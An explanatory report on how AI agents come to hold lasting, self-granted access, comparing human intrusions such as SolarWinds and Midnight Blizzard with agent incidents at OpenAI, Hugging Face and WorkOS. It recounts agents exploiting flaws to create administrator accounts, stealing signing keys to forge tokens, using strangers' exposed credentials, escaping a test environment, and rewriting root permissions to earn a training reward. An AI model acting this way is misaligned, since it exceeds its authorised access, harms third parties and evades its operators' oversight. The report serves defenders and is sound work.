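# Detecting and preventing AI agents from giving themselves lasting access

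## What lasting access is and how an agent can acquire it

On 26 June 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill created two administrator accounts for themselves on one of the company's internal servers. The accounts remained for about nine days, until staff investigating an outage found signs of the intrusion and took the server offline.

An agent, here, is an AI model that acts over many steps through tools such as a shell, a browser or a programming interface. Its operator is the organisation that runs it and answers for what it does. To do useful work, an agent has to get into other systems. Like any program, it does this by presenting a credential, which is anything a system accepts as proof of identity or permission. Standing access is access that stays usable after the agent's task has ended. It is also self-granted if the agent created or widened it for itself without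 the operator's authorisation. Human intruders have long kept their access to networks by similar means, such as planting OAuth apps (explained below) that keep working after the victim has closed the original way in.

### How a program proves who it is

Suppose a company uses an agent to close support tickets. One ticket concerns a missing order, and the agent needs read access to the orders database for about an hour to answer it. It doesn't need to change anything there or open any other database. Before answering a request, the database has to check that it really comes from this agent and that this agent may read orders.

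The company could give the agent an employee's username and password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), an internet standard for delegating access, lists the problems with sharing passwords with programs. The program has to store the password, typically as readable text. It can reach whatever the employee can reach, and the employee can't limit which data it reaches or for how long. The employee also can't shut out one program without changing the password, which shuts out every other program that uses it.

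A service account, which only software uses, at least keeps the agent's actions separate from an employee's. An API key is simpler. It is a secret string that a program sends when it calls a service. API keys often have no expiry date, and a copy works as well as the original. A key made for one hour-long task may still give access to the database two years later because nobody deleted it.

An access token is narrower. It is a string that stands for a particular scope (what the holder may do) and lifetime. A program called an authorization server issues it with the data owner's approval. The right token for the ticket agent would let it read the orders database for one hour, after which the database would refuse the token. An access token often comes with a second string, the refresh token, which the agent can exchange for a new access token when the old one expires. Under Hardt's standard,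 the new token may carry the same permissions or fewer, so a refresh token can extend how long the agent has access but not what it may do. An operator who checks the lifetime of the access token but overlooks the refresh token will badly underestimate how long the agent can get in.

Some systems instead require a certificate, a digital document in which a certificate authority vouches that a public key belongs to a particular name. The program proves its identity by using the matching private key, which it keeps secret.

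Signed tokens rest on a similar idea. The authorization server signs each token with a signing key, and the database checks the signature. Whoever holds the key can make valid tokens, including tokens for other people's accounts. Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025), in *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST, liken failing to protect such keys to giving attackers the "keys to the kingdom". They also point out that signed tokens limit revocation, which means making a credential or grant stop working before it expires. The receiving system decides from the token alone, without asking a central server, which suits services that handle very many requests. A system that keeps a central record of every session (the period from signing in until that sign-in ends) can cut one off when it needs to, but large, distributed systems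 have tended to avoid this design because central checking slows them down.

A system can also ask a person to sign in again after a break, but a service account that fetches data from a cloud service overnight has no one to ask. Galluzzo and Regenscheid note that the system then has to rely on other checks, such as whether the request comes from a registered machine on an approved network and looks like the usual traffic. These checks are less useful with an agent, because requests made with a new key would pass all of them if they came from the agent's usual machine and were much like its usual requests.

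If the company bought its ticket agent from a vendor, the agent may well be an OAuth app, which is a program that its maker has registered to act on data in another service after a user or administrator consents. They usually consent by clicking a button on a screen that lists the permissions the app requests. Hardt gives the example of a woman who lets a printing service fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site without sharing her password with it. The support manager who clicks the button gives the ticket agent access in the same way.

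That click can add a lasting identity to the organisation's directory. In Entra ID, Microsoft's cloud directory for organisations, an app signs in under an identity called a service principal, which determines what the app can do in that organisation and which resources it can reach. Registering an app in the ordinary way creates a service principal automatically, and the people who manage the app can then attach secrets or certificates to it. For an outside vendor's app, the directory adds a service principal when the first person consents, as Microsoft explains in its guide to how applications enter the directory. The service principal remains there after the manager closes the browser, even if the manager thought of the click as permission for only that afternoon's tickets.

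### Four ways to hold too much

The ticket agent needs one permission on one database for an hour. It can come to hold more than that in four ways.

The operator may have given the agent more access than it needs. For example, an operator whose agent only needs to read orders might give it the support team's general database account, because setting up a more limited account takes some work. The general account can also edit customer records, and it never expires. OpenAI gave many of its research agents a shared credential for an internal package server so that they could install software. Agents also used it to leave each other messages on the server, and they didn't need to exploit a security flaw to do so.

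An agent may also find a credential that someone has left exposed. People leave keys in configuration files, chat threads and old code, and a customer may well paste one into a ticket that the agent has to read as part of its job. Agents at OpenAI came across 14 working user credentials in a public dataset on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. An agent can also find credentials while searching for something else. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that failed to find its configuration file, read all the variables on the machine and leaked live passwords.

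A third way for an agent to acquire lasting access is to request access and have somebody approve more than the task needs. For example, a manager with forty tickets waiting might approve a request to read and write to every database. Because the approval is genuine, nothing in the system looks wrong afterwards. Hardt's standard allows the authorization server to issue a token with narrower access than the person approved, but only if somebody has set up the server to do so.

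Finally, the agent may create a credential itself. This requires issuing power, which is any permission to create credentials or grant access. For example, the ticket agent can make its own API key if its service account is allowed to add keys, perhaps because an engineer once needed that permission for a migration.

An agent can use one of these ways to gain another. The agents in the June case started with the shared credential they already had, exploited a flaw in the server's software to gain administrator rights, and then created the accounts.

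An operator has most reason to worry about credentials that an agent creates. When the ticket agent's hour ends, the operator closes the session and revokes the token it issued. If the only problem was that the token allowed too much, this solves it. A key that the agent found in an old ticket still works, but its owner can replace it. An overly generous approval may also still stand, but there should be a record of who gave it. The API key that the agent made forty minutes into the hour is a greater risk than any of these. It has its own secret and its own expiry date, or none, and in most systems nothing ties it to the token that the agent held when it made the key, so the key still works after the operator revokes the token. Nobody at the company asked for the key, so it has no owner who would notice it. A later session of the same agent could use it, and so could an outsider who found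 it.

In one such case, OpenAI recorded that an agent created another administrator account at 16:48 UTC on 19 July. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37 but didn't delete the account until 00:55 the next morning, more than seven hours after they began. They were investigating by then and had good reason to look for such accounts, which an operator closing a routine session after an ordinary ticket would not have.

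Created credentials are probably the rarest of the four, and over-generous grants by far the most common. Over-generous grants also come first in time, because when an agent can issue credentials, an operator has usually given it that power by accident.

### Why no hostile aim is needed

In the known cases, agents acquired lasting access when they could not finish a task in the intended way and had a permission within reach. They did not need to be plotting to stay in the system.

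A clear example comes from a training run at OpenAI. The task was to publish a post on a locally hosted social media site so that its "updated" time read noon on 22 April 2025, but the interface had no function for setting the time. The agent discovered that its browser ran with root privileges (unrestricted control of the machine), rewrote the file that controls who may act as root, and used its new rights to change the timestamp. The run earned a positive reward, which makes the same behaviour more likely in later training.

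Blocked tasks also contributed to the larger incident. The agents were taking a security test in which 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model. Those tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the improvised message board where they pooled their efforts. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the outside evaluation group METR, likewise traced the search for ways to cheat mostly to agents with impossible tasks. It also found that agents joined the attack on Hugging Face while recognising that it was outside their assignment, so the absence of a hostile aim should not be taken to mean that they made an honest mistake.

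How far this applies to a support desk is uncertain. The agents in the security test ran without the safeguards that surround commercial products, and some had far more room to keep trying than a customer's agent gets. OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software of its own products, which could cut the tendency to break into surrounding infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The company measured this on its own models, and the result covers how often an agent tries, not what its account would allow if it did. If the ticket agent's token expires before it has traced the order, and the service account can add API keys, making a key is the shortest way to close the ticket.

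Security researchers call part of this "capability creep", which Chu (2026) defines in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* as an agent gathering permissions or access over a series of tool calls, beyond what any individual task requires, so that a small initial privilege can grow into full control through steps that are each valid. In a companion formal definition, an agent makes the calls a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, and the effect of each call is authorised, but the combined effect, effect(a₁ ∘ a₂ ∘ … ∘ aₙ), exceeds the intended scope. For example, the ticket agent is allowed to read tickets, read the internal handbook, and run a script from the handbook that sets up test users. Each call passes its permission check, but together they create a new user who can open the orders database. Access control that checks each call separately would not prevent this.

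The definition only partly fits self-granted access. Chu assumes that an attacker is behind the steps, either an outsider who plants text for the agent to read or a user who abuses limited legitimate access, but nobody was directing the agent with the timestamp. The survey also classes capability creep among threats that occur within one session, whereas a new credential is harmful because it outlasts the session. The June accounts fall outside the definition because one of the steps relied on a software flaw. The warning about permission checks still applies, since an operator can approve every action on a list without approving the result those actions produce together.

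Three controls help find or disable credentials that an agent has made for itself. Audit logs, which record who did what on a system and when, can show a new account or key soon after it appears. Galluzzo and Regenscheid observe that in many real token compromises, log data and account activity were the only means of detection. Access reviews, in which someone checks at set intervals or after a trigger whether each grant is still justified, can catch credentials that people missed in the logs, but only when a review takes place. Credential lifetimes, after which credentials stop working automatically, end access that nobody has noticed, provided that the agent can neither choose the lifetime nor renew it.

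## How human intruders kept access through apps, keys and service identities

Most of what defenders know about lasting access comes from human intrusions, which victims and investigators have described in detail. An intruder who signs in with a stolen password can expect to lose access when the owner changes the password or an administrator closes the account. Many therefore use the first account to get a second credential that doesn't depend on it. If that works, the dwell time (the time between the creation of unauthorised access and its discovery) can run to months.

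### SolarWinds, 2020

In 2020, intruders from Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in updates to Orion, SolarWinds' network management product. The updates gave them access to the networks of customers who installed them. The intruders then gained administrator rights and moved on to the victims' Microsoft cloud directories.

In the attacks described in Microsoft's *Customer Guidance on Recent Nation-State Cyber Attacks* (2020), the intruders added their own keys and passwords to apps that the victims already used. They usually picked an app that could already read mail, such as a mail-archiving program. A service principal, the identity an app signs in with, can hold several credentials at once, so the app kept working with its own key while the added key let the intruders do whatever the app could do. They could also use their administrator rights to give the app more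 permissions. Microsoft has called adding credentials to existing apps one of the most common ways for attackers to keep access.

Resetting employees' passwords didn't remove these keys, because the keys belonged to the apps. Most of the apps also had permission to read mail without an employee signing in, so the intruders could keep reading an employee's mail after she changed her password. In some networks, the intruders had also stolen the signing key for the company's sign-in system, which let them create tokens with any lifetime they chose.

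The directory's audit log records each credential that someone adds to an app. *Detecting Post-Compromise Threat Activity in Microsoft Cloud Environments*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, advised defenders to put all such changes on a timeline and look for dormant apps that had come back into use. Intruders sometimes made this harder by creating an app, using it to add a credential to another app and then deleting it, so an investigator who traced the change would find that the first app no longer existed. The standard Microsoft licence also kept audit records for only 90 days. A more expensive licence kept them for a year, but only from the day the customer bought it.

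The intruders' reading of the mail was even harder to spot. They connected occasionally from a rented server and called the same mail interface as the real app, so their access was, in Microsoft's words, "hidden amongst normal traffic".

The security company Malwarebytes (2021) reported that the same intruders got into its Microsoft directory by another route, since it didn't use SolarWinds products. They added a certificate to the service principal of a dormant email protection product and used it to request employees' mail. The product still had the broad access to mail that it had needed when it was in use. Malwarebytes began investigating only after Microsoft warned it on 15 December 2020 that the app was behaving suspiciously. It found that the intruders had reached only a limited part of its internal email.

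Nobody can give one figure for how long the added keys lasted. Most of the malicious Orion files on Microsoft's list first appeared in March 2020, and Microsoft published its guidance on 13 December, so some victims may have had intruders in their networks for nine months. A victim with the standard licence who checked that day would have found log entries going back only to mid-September, so the record of a key added in June would already have been gone.

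That gap helps explain why the remedy was so drastic. Microsoft advised organisations that suspected a compromise to remove all user and app access, review the configuration of each account and app, and issue new credentials. Microsoft's *Advice for incident responders on recovery from systemic identity compromise* (2020) warned that core business processes would probably suffer in the meantime. It put restoring trustworthy communications first. The intruders had often targeted the mailboxes of IT and security staff, so they might have read a clean-up plan sent by email.

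### Midnight Blizzard, 2023–24

Three years later the same Russian service, which Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, broke into Microsoft itself. The attack involved two of the company's separate cloud directories, or tenants: the corporate one, which held employees' mail, and an old one for testing. Microsoft detected the attack on 12 January 2024 and later published the main steps. Outside analysts have tried to fill in the rest.

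1. The intruders guessed the password of an account in the test tenant. They tried a few common passwords on a small number of accounts, slowly enough to avoid locking them, and routed the attempts through home internet connections. The account didn't require multifactor authentication, meaning a second proof of identity besides the password.
2. They found an old test OAuth app that had elevated rights in the corporate tenant, and took it over. Microsoft doesn't explain how. An analyst's reading in The Stack is that they added a new credential to it, which the first account could have done if it held a common administrator role for apps.
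3. They created further OAuth apps of their own.
4. They created a new user account and used it to consent to those apps in the corporate tenant. As SpecterOps' *Microsoft Breach* (2024) explains, this consent created a service principal there for each app. An ordinary user can do this as long as the app requests only permissions that don't need an administrator's approval.
5. They used the old test app to grant their new apps a role that opens mailboxes. Consent alone could not have done this, because users can't consent to more than they themselves may do.
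6. They signed in as the new apps and read employees' mail, including that of senior leaders.

The old test app mattered most because it could grant access. Wiz's *Midnight Blizzard attack on Microsoft corporate environment* infers that the app may have had permission to create users, assign administrator roles, create apps and grant apps new permissions. Microsoft has not confirmed that list, but it reports that the intruders used the app to grant the mailbox role, so the app must have had at least that power. Someone presumably set it up for a test and never removed its rights.

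According to the account in The Stack, the intruders registered their new apps in the corporate tenant, while SpecterOps places the apps in the test tenant. If SpecterOps is right, the intruders could attach new secrets to their apps in the neglected test tenant and use those secrets to enter the corporate one. A defender who watched only the corporate tenant for new secrets would then have missed them.

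Resetting the test account's password would have locked the intruders out of that account only. By then they also had the old app, several new apps with their own credentials, and a new user account whose password they had presumably set. Deleting that user would probably not have been enough either, because the role that gave access to mailboxes was assigned to the apps.

Microsoft's investigators found the intrusion by reviewing audit logs and activity on Exchange Web Services, the programming interface through which the apps read mail, and by using what they already knew of this group's habits. So the intruders seem to have been detected through their mail reading, some time after they had created the apps, the user and the grant. It would arguably have been better to catch them when they created these, since apps read mail constantly but rarely receive a role that gives access to mailboxes.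 Microsoft's guidance to customers includes a rule that raises an alert when an app is granted such a role.

The intruders had access for about six or seven weeks from late November 2023, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Shares New Guidance in Wake of 'Midnight Blizzard' Cyberattack*. Few organisations could have expected to detect them sooner, because few have investigators who know the intruders from earlier attacks.

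Microsoft says it acted immediately to disrupt the attack and shut the intruders out, but it doesn't list what it deleted. Its advice to others, which gives a better idea of the work involved, is to check the privileges of every user and service principal, especially identities that nobody recognises or uses, and to remove mailbox permissions that no app still needs. Microsoft adds that its current policies would require multifactor authentication on a test tenant set up today. With that requirement, a guessed password alone would not have let the intruders in, though the old app could still have done just as much for anyone with legitimate access to the test tenant.

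### Salesloft Drift, 2025

In the summer of 2025, an intruder took data from hundreds of companies without creating anything in their systems. The companies used Drift, a website chatbot from the software firm Salesloft, and had each consented to let it act on their data in Salesforce, where they kept customer records and support cases. Drift stored the resulting OAuth tokens in its own cloud environment, and the intruder copied them from there.

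*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the theft from 8 August to at least 18 August. The intruder exported large amounts of data and searched it for passwords and cloud keys that would open other systems. Google, where Larsen and colleagues work, told Cybersecurity Dive that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. This figure is not a count of confirmed thefts.

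Salesforce accepted the tokens because each customer had approved Drift, perhaps years earlier, so the intruders did not need the customers' passwords. Changing the password of the administrator who gave the approval would not have withdrawn it. Salesloft held the tokens, so the customers could not have guarded them better.

The intruder deleted the query jobs used for the export, but Salesforce's logs survived, and the internet services company Cloudflare (2025) used them to reconstruct its own breach almost to the second. The intruder first signed in at 22:14 UTC on 12 August and spent parts of the next few days counting records and studying how the support team worked. The export, on 17 August, took just over three minutes and contained the text of Cloudflare's support cases. Cloudflare later found 104 of its own API tokens in that text, which some customers had evidently pasted in while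 asking for help. It replaced all 104 and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

Salesforce and Salesloft told Cloudflare about the theft on 23 August. They had already ended the access on 20 August by revoking every Drift token for Salesforce. This was quick because a single vendor had issued the app and could cut it off for all customers at once.

By 28 August, Google had established that the intruder had also used Drift tokens to read email in a few Google Workspace accounts, and it told customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised. Salesloft replaced the keys it managed centrally, but customers who had connected Drift to other services with API keys had to revoke those themselves, one service at a time. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September, according to its *Trust Center*. Meanwhile, Salesforce suspended its connection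 to Salesloft's main product as well, although nobody had found malicious activity there. As a result, even customers whose data had not been stolen lost the use of their sales tools for a time.

### The guest user at Salesloft

The intruder did create a new identity earlier, at Salesloft itself. Between March and June 2025, it had access to the company's account on GitHub, a service where companies store code. It downloaded code from several repositories, added a guest user to the account and set up workflows, which are scripts that GitHub runs automatically. The security firm Mandiant, which Salesloft hired to investigate, also found that the intruder had used personal access tokens (GitHub's version of an API key) to hunt for secrets. From there the intruder reached Drift's cloud environment and the customers' tokens.

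A guest user signs in with its own password or key, and a workflow runs without anyone signing in, so both could have stayed in place even if Salesloft had reset every employee's password in April.

Mandiant reported the guest user in early September, after an investigation that began in late August because customers' data had gone missing. Salesloft doesn't say which record revealed the guest user. But guest users appear in the account's list of people with access, and anyone who had compared that list with the company's real contractors in the spring would have had a good chance of noticing a name that didn't belong.

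Mandiant dates the whole intrusion from 22 March to 5 September 2025, more than five months, although the theft from Salesforce lasted only ten or eleven days. To end the intrusion, Salesloft replaced the secrets it found in its code and stopped allowing access to its GitHub account through personal access tokens or by outside collaborators. Blocking them all was sensible, because checking whether each token and collaborator was legitimate would have taken longer, and one mistake would have left the intruder a way back in.

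There is less public evidence here than in the Microsoft case. Salesloft hasn't explained what the guest user or the workflows did, so the intruder may have added them as a backup and relied on stolen tokens throughout. The episode is good evidence that an identity created by an intruder can go unnoticed for months, but weaker evidence that the guest user kept the intruder in.

### Klue, 2026

A more recent case involved Klue, a company that sells business intelligence and, like Drift, connected to its customers' Salesforce data through OAuth. On 11 June 2026, an intruder used a previously leaked GitHub personal access token to add code to the service that ran these connections, according to Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary*. The code collected customers' access and refresh tokens, which the intruder used to copy Salesforce data.

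*Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Klue's chief executive blamed a "compromised legacy credential". According to ThaiCERT's *Salesforce Disables Klue Integration After OAuth Token Theft Affects Some Customer Data* (2026), Huntress, a security company among the victims, described an old testing credential that still worked although nobody used it any more. Both descriptions probably refer to the same credential.

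This time the intruder created a piece of code. Changing passwords would not have affected it, and even revoking all the stolen tokens would have failed while the code was still running, because customers who reconnected would have given it new ones. Klue therefore removed the code, revoked credentials and tokens, and disabled the connections that might have been affected. Salesforce shut off the app on 17 June.

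Klue detected the intrusion on 12 June, one day after it began. ReliaQuest, a security company and Klue customer, had noticed suspicious activity first and alerted Klue. A one-day dwell time is short compared with the other cases, but at least five cybersecurity firms, including ReliaQuest, confirmed that someone had got into their Salesforce accounts.

The Klue theft is one of several attacks on OAuth connections. Trend Micro describes another from March 2026, in which an attacker used a stolen OAuth token to enter the Google Workspace account of an employee at Vercel, a web hosting company, and then reached Vercel's internal systems. SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026) attributes both the Drift and Klue thefts to the criminal group ShinyHunters, which had earlier tricked employees into approving a malicious app. The Klue attribution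 is doubtful because a different group, Icarus, claimed that theft.

For people who run agents, the Klue incident is the best warning about old credentials and speed. But the Midnight Blizzard incident is the closest match to self-granted access, because the intruders used existing permissions to create new identities and then gave those identities more rights.

### How far the comparison with agents holds

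These cases are good evidence of what a credential makes possible once it exists, but not of how often an agent will create one. The intruders set out to gain and keep access, while the agents in the known cases were mostly trying to finish a task.

Valid credentials pose almost the same problem with AI agents as with human intruders. Salesforce had no technical reason to refuse a Drift token, and a mail server will answer a proper request from an archiving app, whoever is behind the request. If the ticket agent from the earlier example makes itself an API key, the orders database will accept that key too.

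An agent's key would be harder to pick out than an intruder's. Salesloft could tell customers that any connection using a Drift token from outside Drift's published internet addresses was suspect, because the real chatbot always connected from the same few addresses. Address checks were already of little use against Midnight Blizzard, which used home internet connections, and a key used from the agent's usual machine would pass them.

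Forgotten identities are also a risk with AI agents. Malwarebytes had a dormant email product, Microsoft had an old test account and an old test app, and Klue had a credential left over from testing. All of these were created for good reasons, but nobody was responsible for removing them. An agent searching a network for a way to complete its task will come across the same kinds of leftovers, and it can try them much faster than a person can.

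An AI agent has got in through a neglected credential at least once. In October 2026, a security researcher was testing an agent's hacking skill when it escaped from its test environment and got into an internal sales tool at WorkOS, a company that sells sign-in software. According to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident*, the tool accepted a weak, predictable credential meant only for developers' own machines. WorkOS had already moved most of its internal tools to a better-protected platform, but not this one. The agent first got in on 25 October, and WorkOS noticed on 30 October, after the agent had copied records in bulk. WorkOS doesn't report that the agent created any access of its own, so the case is evidence only of the risk from neglected credentials.

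Human intruders and AI agents are less alike in how an attack begins. An intruder has to do something illegitimate to get in, such as guessing a password or poisoning an update, and much of an organisation's security is there to stop this. An operator's own agent is already inside, with rights the operator gave it. In the attack on Microsoft, an agent in the intruder's place would have started in the test tenant with a valid account, one step away from the old app. Multifactor authentication on that account would not have stopped the agent, but removing the old app's power to grant access would have stopped both the agent and the intruder.

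In return, the operator has one large advantage, which is access to the agent's transcripts. These record the commands the agent ran, the results it received and often the reasoning it wrote down. The operator can search them for every command that creates a user, a key or a grant, and delete whatever those commands created. Cloudflare had to work out from database queries what its intruder was probably trying to do, and the SolarWinds victims had to distrust every app and account because they had no such record.

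Transcripts still have limits. If the agent runs a script that creates a test user, the transcript may show only that the script ran. Someone also has to read the transcripts. In the WorkOS case, matching the researcher's records of times and requests against the company's logs established who was responsible, but the researcher came forward only after WorkOS had published a notice about the intrusion. WorkOS took five days to notice the intrusion, and the records did nothing to shorten that time. They belonged to the researcher, so WorkOS could not have consulted them on its own. A company that finds an unfamiliar key made by someone else's agent is in much the same position as any other victim of an intrusion.

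Agents may also make no effort to hide. The human intruders all covered their tracks in some way, by deleting export jobs, routing traffic through private homes or removing the app they had used to plant a key. The agent at WorkOS pulled records so fast that an employee noticed the surge in a connected system. A simple alert that a patient spy would know how to avoid could well catch an agent. Operators shouldn't rely on this, though, because an agent can leave things out when it reports on its work.

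Human intruders and AI agents probably differ most in what they do with a credential after making it. Intruders come back to use it, which is often how defenders find them. Microsoft's investigators noticed apps reading mail, and ReliaQuest noticed activity in its Salesforce data. The ticket agent might make a key to finish one ticket, find the missing order and never use the key again. Defenders would then see no unusual traffic, only the log entry from when the agent made the key. But the key would still work, and the leftover credential at Klue had also sat unused until an intruder tried it.

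## What AI agents have done with credentials so far

Other agents can pick up a leftover credential too. On 19 July 2026, agents at OpenAI found a signing key that earlier agents had stolen six days before, and used it to make themselves administrators of an internal server. The theft was part of a longer incident that began in the spring with a few training tasks that agents couldn't complete and led to an intrusion at a second company, Hugging Face. OpenAI has published a timeline of the main events, most of them timed to the minute, so readers can trace several of the credentials from the moment an agent obtained them.

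### One credential for many agents

OpenAI ran each of its research agents' runs in a separate container, a sealed-off environment. Many of the containers had no direct internet access and relied on the package server described earlier. Many runs shared one credential for that server, so it treated them all as one user, and an agent could find what another agent had left there.

An agent first wrote a file to the server on 20 April. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing protein database left a note asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. The notes grew into the message board described earlier.

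Agents also began using strangers' credentials. On 13 May, an agent used a Hugging Face user's publicly exposed token to search the site for the missing file. On 26 May, agents found six exposed tokens and used them to create a Hugging Face repository and set up a small program there that relayed requests to the rest of the internet. Such a relay can keep working after the run that made it ends, so it was already a form of lasting access, and it was set up under a real user's account without that user's consent. OpenAI has no evidence that this episode was connected to the attack in July. One of its teams noticed an agent using the message board and reaching the internet at about this time, but the company doesn't describe any response.

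### Two administrator accounts

Agents found a flaw in the part of the package server that renews tokens. At 20:15 UTC on 26 June, they used it to turn the shared credential into a token with administrator rights. They created one administrator account at 20:28 and a second at 20:37.

The token already let the agents do almost anything on the server, but the accounts would outlast it, and repairing the flaw would not have removed them. Later that evening, the agents downloaded a plugin, an add-on that runs inside the server, and by 29 June they were running commands through it. The plugin gave them another way to keep control, which would not have appeared in any list of accounts.

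The first alert came on Saturday 27 June, when a monitoring tool detected a port sweep, in which a program tries many network addresses to see which ones answer. Responders traced the sweep to the security test and found that agents were using the package server to post messages to each other and to get into the network. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The two accounts were at most 28 hours old at that point, and one had "admin" in its name. Listing the server's administrators would have taken minutes and probably exposed both. But the responders had an innocent explanation for the scanning, because the agents were taking a hacking test, where scanning a network is normal. An operator whose agent closes support tickets would have no such explanation for a port sweep, and so has less excuse for leaving the agent running.

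The intrusion was discovered because the agents used the package server so heavily that it stopped responding late on 4 July. While restoring it the next day, responders found an unauthorised user, the plugins and several changed settings. OpenAI mentions one unauthorised user in its account of this search but lists two in its timetable, so the responders may have missed one at first. That would have made little difference, because they took the whole server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. The accounts might have lasted far longer if the agents had put less load on the server.

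A rebuilt server came online in the early hours of 6 July. OpenAI stopped giving the shared credential to new runs, blocked the route that the agents had exploited and restricted the requests they could make. It resumed its tests on 7 July. The leaders of the incident response still didn't know about the message board, even though on-call staff had identified it ten days before. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July.

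### One-year tokens and a signing key

On 9 July, agents obtained access tokens from the rebuilt server without signing in. The tokens were valid for a year. The agents then tried to gain administrator rights and failed. The tokens' narrow scope therefore worked as intended, but their lifetime was far longer than any test run could need. OpenAI doesn't explain whether the agents asked for a year or the server offered it by default. It also doesn't describe revoking the tokens, but it later removed the package server from its research environment, which would have made them useless there.

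Meanwhile, agents kept finding credentials that people had exposed. On 9 July they found a customer's login for a file-storage service in a public archive, and until 13 July they used the account to store files, attack code and more credentials. On 10 July they found the 14 Hugging Face credentials mentioned earlier. An agent checked that these allowed changes to the accounts and then posted the credentials on the message board.

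METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board between 8 and 13 July, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. Any of them could use what another had found, so the risk from exposed credentials was far higher than an operator would normally estimate from what one agent might come across in one session.

On 13 July, agents exploited a different flaw to run code on the package server and stole its signing key. They forged an administrator token with the key, and the server accepted it. Half an hour later, they used the token to list the server's users, groups and permissions.

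A stolen signing key is harder to deal with than an unauthorised account, which an administrator can see in a list and delete. A token forged with the key doesn't appear in the server's records because the server never issued it, and blocking that token doesn't stop the thief from signing another. The administrator has to replace the key, but that requires knowing it was stolen, and OpenAI detected nothing suspicious until 19 July.

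### The credentials at Hugging Face

The agents attacked Hugging Face to look for material that might help them pass their test. They got in through flaws in how the company processed user-uploaded datasets. One of the first things they obtained, on 11 July, was the set of passwords and keys in a data-processing program's settings. From then on, they made much of their progress by using one credential to get another.

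The most valuable stolen credential belonged to a connector, a program that links Hugging Face's clusters (groups of machines) to a tool for managing access to them. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of Hugging Face's own findings, a set-up error had placed the connector's account in a group with full administrator rights. When an agent used the credential at 22:43 UTC on 11 July, it became an administrator of several clusters at once. OpenAI, however, reports administrator-equivalent access to only one cluster and describes that access as read-only.

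Whichever is right, the error was ordinary. The connector presumably never used the extra rights in its daily work, so nobody had a reason to check them. Once the agent held the credential, it didn't need to exploit another flaw, and a correct entry in the group list would have stopped it at that step.

The agents took a signing key from Hugging Face as well. They used it to forge a token, and on 12 July they used that token to download a 731 MB private file from a user's account. They also used a stolen key for the company's private network to enrol a machine of their choosing. noze reports that they could reach 181 devices that way. Enrolment is easy to overlook in a clean-up because an enrolled machine is neither a user nor a key. Responders who had replaced every password and token would still have had to find and remove the machine.

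Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) lists overly broad access and long-lived credentials among the weaknesses involved, and concedes that a capable human attacker could have exploited them too. The difference was the number of attempts. Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions that the agents took in four and a half days, most of which led nowhere. A human intruder may give up on a credential after it fails, but these agents often returned to earlier leads. A forgotten credential is therefore not much safer for being hard to find or seeming to open nothing important.

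Hugging Face's security systems raised alerts during the attack, but the company's accounts of what happened next don't quite agree. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which Hugging Face published on 16 July, says its detection system discovered the intrusion by connecting separate signals. In its later timeline, as noze summarises it, the company conceded that several systems produced signals but that nobody raised their priority or connected them while the attack was under way.

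Both descriptions could be accurate if the connection came late. The main intrusion took place over a weekend, and the agents' last recorded action was on Monday afternoon, after the security team had cut off their network access. One improvement Hugging Face announced is that serious alerts now reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend's alerts may have waited for someone to read them. The agents gained cluster administrator rights late on Saturday evening, so a delay until Monday would have mattered a great deal.

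Hugging Face revoked the credentials it knew the agents had reached, began replacing others as a precaution and advised its users to replace their own tokens. The wider replacement was wise because, according to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that the investigators eventually recovered. Replacing only those would have left most of the stolen credentials working.

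### Other agents use the stolen key

The agents that found OpenAI's stolen signing key on 19 July ran on a different internal model from the earlier agents and were taking part in a separate test. The earlier agents had left the key in a part of the package server that required no sign-in, along with the material needed to decrypt it and code for forging tokens. OpenAI had not replaced the key, so the server accepted the administrator token that the later agents made, which let them become administrators without repeating the original theft.

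OpenAI points out that agents able to create new administrator credentials at will do not need to keep a program hidden on the server. This makes the usual signs of lasting access, such as unfamiliar accounts and strange software, less useful to defenders. The only sign may be a secret that has been in the wrong place for six days.

At 12:03, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity by the package server's identities. By 14:43, agents had stolen more tokens and used cloud credentials to read 956 secrets from the company's central store, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. Four and three-quarter hours after the alert, an agent created the administrator account described earlier, which responders were slow to delete.

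OpenAI doesn't explain why the agent sought an account when agents could already forge administrator tokens. Unlike a forged token, an account can survive the replacement of the signing key. Responders who dealt with only the stolen key or only the account would have left the other in place.

In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, shut down six containers that agents had started, and disabled 311 repositories that had served as the message board. OpenAI's timetable dates only three administrator accounts, two from June and one from July, so outsiders can't work out how long at least 19 of the 22 existed before removal. If agents created all 22 after the server was rebuilt on 6 July, they created three every two days on average.

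Deleting the accounts was quick, but OpenAI also rebuilt the compromised cluster, its database and its storage, because agents had held such extensive rights there that it could not rely on finding every change. It also had to work out which access to cut first, and the order matters in any clean-up of this kind.

Stolen credentials also led OpenAI to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, which had not known which model was behind the intrusion. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored elsewhere, and it contacted the company to have them revoked. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI realized it was responsible when it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials.

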